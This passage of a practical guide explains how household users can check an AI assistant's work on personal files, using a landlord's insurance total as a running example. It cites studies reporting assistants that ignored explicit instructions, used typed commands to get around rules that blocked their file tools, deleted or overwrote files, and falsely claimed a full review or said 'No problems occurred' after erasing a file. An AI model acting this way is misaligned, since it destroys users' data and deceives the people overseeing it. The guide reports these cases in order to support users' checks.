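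Restricting the assistant to one folder solves only part of the problem. In 42% of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the harm reached beyond the project the assistant was working on. In the rest, it stayed inside the project, where a folder restriction would not have helped but a copy of the files would have. Instructions and settings are weaker protection than a copy. The assistant ignored an explicit instruction in 38 of the 290 reports. In 77 reports, including some of those 38, the rules covered the assistant's own file tools but not its command line, so it could use a typed command to do what the rules had just blocked.

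A copy can still contain links back to the originals, as the developer with 614 junctions discovered.

The last step before work begins is to have the assistant restate the goal. The landlord could write, "Before you start, tell me what you will produce, which period and whose records it covers, and how we will know it is finished." If the reply mentions January to December 2025, she can spot the misread goal, provided she knows which year her accountant needs. If she doesn't, she can forward the reply to the accountant. Defining "finished", for example as twelve payments each supported by a bank statement, also lets her do the later checks by counting.

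This check has been partly tested. Clarifying questions raised success in the experiments described earlier, and a list of the assistant's assumptions seemed to help reviewers in one of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. But an assistant can restate a goal correctly and still depart from it later. Zhong and colleagues attribute 28 of their reports partly to instructions that were lost when the harness condensed a long session. These reports show that the problem occurs, but not how often. They are a good reason to repeat an important rule just before a risky step, or to split a long job into several short sessions.

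### After the search

Once the assistant has searched, the landlord can ask it to list the files it will rely on, with each file's full path, the date inside the document and the reason for choosing it. The date the computer shows is less reliable than the one inside the document, as the reopened draft agreement illustrated. The landlord should also ask the assistant for the five closest candidates it rejected.

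The list of files the assistant rejected is often more informative than the list of files it chose. If a landlord remembers both a draft and a signed tenancy agreement but only one appears across the two lists, the search has missed the other. If the assistant chose the draft and rejected the signed copy, she can correct the mistake before it affects anything. Opening one or two of the listed files takes seconds and can expose an invented one, such as the health journal one agent made up in HippoCamp. The name on a document can also show that the record belongs to the user's parent or pet.

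The lists cannot include a file the search never returned. The stated reasons may also sound convincing even when the choice is wrong, so the landlord should rely more on the paths and dates.

Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that an assistant settle on the smallest sufficient set of files before it answers, then trace the finished answer back to particular places in them. None of the systems they tested did this final check, and they did not test whether adding it helps. They did test Self-RAG, which grades the passages it retrieves during the search. It answered six of the 60 profiling questions correctly, while standard retrieval without the grading answered 16. The two systems may differ in other ways, but the result gives no reason to expect that an assistant can make up for a bad search by grading what it found. The landlord knows things about her files that the assistant doesn't,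 so the list is more useful when she reads it herself.

### Before anything disappears

Approval prompts usually show a command, which may reveal little about its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run. The landlord should ask about the effects instead: "Don't delete anything yet. List the real location of every file you would remove, after following all shortcuts and links, with the number of files and their total size."

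In the Davidov case, such a list would have shown thousands of photos in a folder the assistant took to be empty. In the August 2026 backup case, it would have shown the user's documents and desktop. The list might have failed with the junctions, because an assistant that counts files with the same faulty method it uses to delete them would have reported 7,332 files, the number the developer expected.

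Moving the files gives better protection, because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the mistake in time. The landlord makes a folder called "To delete", has the assistant move the files there, compares the number of files before and after, and empties the folder a month later. She should create the folder by hand, since Gemini CLI lost Gupta's files by moving them to a folder that did not exist. It should also be on the same drive as the files. Moving a folder within a drive normally changes only where the computer lists it and leaves the targets of any links alone. Moving it to another drive means copying the contents and then deleting the originals, and some programs follow links when they do that. In the junction case, moving the old test folder in one piece would probably have left the live files untouched.

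None of this helps when an assistant overwrites a file, and a prompt that appears only for deletions would not flag it. In the cases Zhong and colleagues analysed, harmful writing was slightly more common than deletion, at 44% against 39%.

Products differ in which actions need the user's approval. Claude Cowork requests permission before it permanently deletes a file, but Anthropic warns that this protection does not cover computer use, in which Claude clicks and types in the user's own programs. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the company's agents for organisations ask for human approval by default before actions that write, though whoever sets up an agent can change this. Users can also weaken the protection. One person switched off delete protection in Cursor, a programming editor, so that its agent could clear out duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90%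 of the project. It is safer to restore a restriction once the job it was lifted for is done.

### Tests of previews and undo

Zhong and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of these precautions. They built YoloFS, a file system that holds an assistant's changes in a waiting area until the user accepts them. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the assistant a summary of the files created, changed and deleted. The assistant can return to an earlier snapshot.

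The researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, one supposed code formatter deleted documentation. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask in the other. With YoloFS, it reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for damage.

In the remaining three tasks, the assistant saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project's source files to a new folder and then deleted the originals. The assistant noticed the deletion but took it to be a normal part of the job. The changes were still waiting for approval, so a user could have rejected them, but the experiment included no users to make that decision. Given the evidence on how people review changes, these three probably should not be counted as caught.

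The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and the system's designers also designed the tasks. The test doesn't separate the effect of the summary from the effect of being able to undo. The evaluation did measure false alarms, which many studies of checks leave out. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It interrupted the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Household users are unlikely to install an experimental Linux file system, but they can imitate it by letting the assistant work on a copy, checking which files changed, and only then replacing the originals.

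*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of dealing with errors on 82 engineering tasks. The agent carried on, started again with notes on earlier attempts, had a second model review each action before taking it, or returned to an earlier checkpoint with notes. Returning to a checkpoint led to the most completed tasks with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. With advance review, GPT-5.4 mini completed about as many tasks as it did by carrying on, while GPT-5.4 completed markedly fewer. The researchers were testing their own system. They measured completed tasks, so the reviewer may still have blocked some harmful actions.

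If the same holds for household files, a landlord whose spreadsheet has gone wrong should return to the last good copy and start a new session with a note about the mistake, rather than ask the assistant to repair the spreadsheet.

Undo functions have gaps that a user may discover too late. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes an assistant, OpenDev, whose basic undo log records only the changes it makes with its own file tools. The log omits changes made by other programs, so OpenDev also takes a snapshot at each step that modifies files. The system built by Zhuang and colleagues cannot reverse anything outside the working folder, such as a message to an online service. *Planarian* (2026) addresses this by recording an opposite action for each remote change, and reports an overhead of only 3%. Even so, deleting a sent email from the landlord's mailbox has little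 effect if her accountant has already read it.

Restoring too much is another risk. In *EvoUndo* (2026), restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tests that required undoing one change while keeping a later, valid one. This was bound to fail because restoring a full snapshot discards every later change, but people can easily make the same mistake with a backup. If the landlord finds a wrong repair bill in May, she should restore only that cell or file.

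### Before relying on the result

The landlord should check any claim that would change what she does by reading the source passage in the original document, along with the sentences around it. Searching for a few of the quoted words usually finds the passage in seconds, unless the document is a scan without searchable text. This check catches invented and altered quotations, and the surrounding sentences show whether the assistant left out a qualifier such as "probably". Reading only the quotation in the assistant's reply is not enough, because the EBU found that assistants sometimes reword text inside quotation marks.

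An accurate quotation can still come from the wrong file. The draft tenancy agreement gives the rent as £950, so a quotation from it passes this check even though the rent in the signed agreement is £975. While the document is open, the landlord should check its date and signatures and look for a later version.

Opening the sources has had mixed results in tests. The model in *Counting the Bandages* did much better when it looked up the underlying lines. But the people studied by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted just as many wrong answers when the display included source links, which are only useful to someone who follows them and knows what to look for.

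Checking a total requires a different method, because repeating the sum repeats its assumptions. The landlord can search for her insurer's name in her bank's app, set the dates and add up the payments on a calculator. That would reveal a missing month, a misread digit or the inclusion of the quote she never accepted. It would miss payments from another account, and it wouldn't reveal that the total covers the wrong year if she entered the wrong dates herself. This check takes almost as much work as the original task, so she might reasonably skip the assistant next time.

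It helps to choose a check whose answer the user already knows. For example, a charge and an equal refund should cancel out, and a landlord knows that twelve payments of £105 make £1,260.

Asking the assistant what it did not find or read takes a minute, but the answer may be wrong. The agents tested by Smyth and colleagues often claimed a full review that they had not done. One assistant in the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. It works better to ask for something countable. The landlord could ask for a table with one row per month, showing the file, payment date and amount, or the word "missing". For her six inspection notes, she could ask for the date and last sentence of each, then open one note to check them. The assistant can still invent a row, but it can't cover up a missing one by saying that it read everything.

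For edited documents, it is useful to compare the new version with the earlier one. Microsoft Word has a Compare command on its Review tab, and Google Docs can highlight the changes between versions. For a spreadsheet, the landlord can put the old and new tables on sheets named Old and New, and fill a third sheet with a formula such as `=IF(Old!B2=New!B2,"","changed")`. If the assistant has inserted a row, every line below it will appear to have changed, so she would have to line up the rows first. The formula also misses changes that don't affect the displayed values, such as unhiding a worksheet or replacing the formula for an average with a fixed number.

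A quicker check for a spreadsheet is to compare its total before and after the edit. Suppose the landlord's costs came to £8,400 before the assistant entered £1,260 for insurance. The new total should be £9,660. If the repair bill has changed from £1,080 to £1,008, the total will be £9,588, which is £72 too low. A difference divisible by nine is a familiar bookkeeping sign of two swapped digits. The check takes under a minute but misses altered text and errors that cancel out.

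For a whole folder, she can count the files, sort them by the date they last changed, and check any that changed during the session without her asking. Programs can check for changes more thoroughly. Between tests, Tang and colleagues reset each workspace by comparing it with a clean copy, restoring missing files, deleting extra ones and replacing any whose contents produced a different fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Folder-comparison programs can find differences in a similar way, but the user still has to tell requested changes from mistakes.

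### Who should do the checking

Asking the same assistant "Are you sure?" is the easiest way to review its work and probably the weakest. The assistant can still see its earlier reasoning, and agents in TreasuryQA Bench sometimes reported a wrong figure after their own check had pointed to the right one. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the assistant reacted to causing harm, it carried on as though nothing had happened in 68%. In the YoloFS test, the same model did the work and reviewed it, but it was also given a fresh list of what had changed. Assistants seem to review their work better when they receive new facts about the result.

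A new session, or a different model, at least starts without the first session's assumptions. If the landlord shows it only the total, it can judge little more than whether the number looks plausible. She should instead give it her request and the files, without the first answer, and compare the two totals. If they differ, at least one is wrong. Matching totals can still both be wrong, since agents in TreasuryQA Bench sometimes repeated the same wrong number on every attempt. Experiments with DELEGATE-52 also found that a second model is a poor judge of whether two documents match.

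A program is the best reviewer when someone can state the check exactly, as with a file count, a sum or a comparison of cells. Fatigue and persuasive wrong answers don't affect it, but it can't detect that "last year" means the tax year. This ranking, with a program first and self-review last, is an inference from separate studies, none of which compared all three kinds of reviewer on the same personal files.

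### The insurance total again

The landlord now repeats her request with the checks in place. The assistant replies that it will add up payments to her insurer from January to December 2025. She asks her accountant, who needs the total for 6 April 2025 to 5 April 2026, and corrects the period. The assistant then lists twelve statements, rejects the unaccepted quote as "not a payment", and returns twelve monthly rows of £105, which add up to £1,260.

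Without these steps, each wrong result could have slipped past several other checks.

| Wrong result | Check that catches it | Checks it would pass |
|---|---|---|
| £1,230 for calendar 2025 | Restating the goal, if she knows or asks which year is needed | Opening the sources, adding up the payments, counting twelve months |
| £1,176 from the quote | Listing the chosen files | Finding the £98 in the document, multiplying it by twelve |
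| £1,125 without September | Asking for one row per month | Opening the eleven statements, adding up their payments |
| Repair bill changed to £1,008 | Comparing the sheet with its earlier copy | Every check on the insurance figure |

The order matters in the third case. If she first notices the missing month and adds September's £105, she gets £1,230, a complete total for the wrong year.

As a final precaution, she can send the accountant "£1,230, paid from January to December 2025" instead of just the number. The accountant knows which year the return covers and would probably spot the mistake, even if the landlord had skipped the other checks.

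### How much checking is worthwhile

The rule for clarifying questions extends to checks. A check is worth making if

p × d × C > q

where p is the chance that the result contains an error, d is the share of such errors the check catches, C is the cost of an error that nobody notices, and q is the cost of the check, including time lost to false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an error that would take two hours to sort out later, and a check catches half of such errors. The check saves six minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes three minutes but not if it takes fifteen.

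A second check may help less than expected because it can miss the same errors as the first. Two checks that each catch half of the errors would together catch three quarters if their misses were unrelated. But opening the sources and adding up the payments both fail to catch the mistaken calendar-year total. Pairing checks that look for different failures, such as restating the goal and comparing versions, is usually a better use of the same time.

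For everyday tasks, such as finding a recipe or listing which warranties have expired, a short routine of about three minutes is enough.

1. Name the period, person or place in the request, and have the assistant state how it understands the job.
2. Let it only read files, or give it copies, and allow no deletions.
3. Ask for the names and dates of the files it used, and for anything it could not find.
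4. Open the file that matters most to the answer.

Money, health, legal matters and irreplaceable files justify more work.

1. Make a backup, open a file from it and disconnect it.
2. Give the assistant copies of only the files it needs. Turn on manual approval, which Anthropic recommends when mistakes would be hard to undo.
3. Have it restate the goal and what counts as finished. Confirm both with the person who will use the result, such as an accountant, doctor or solicitor.
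4. Read the lists of chosen and rejected files. On medical and legal documents, check the name, date of birth or signature in the document itself.
5. Before any deletion, repeat the rules, get the list of real paths and the file count, and have the assistant move the files to a folder made by hand.
6. Open the passage behind every figure, dose, date or clause that someone will act on.
7. Recompute totals from a different source, and have the assistant account for every month or document in a table.
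8. Compare each edited file with its earlier copy before replacing the original.
9. Pass on the result with its period, its sources and any gaps.

The fuller routine might take half an hour, longer than the 20 minutes the landlord would need to add up her insurance payments by hand. It makes more sense for a job like sorting 600 receipts, where the backup and the restated goal take no longer than for 12. For the insurance figure, she could have the assistant find the statements, then add up the payments herself.
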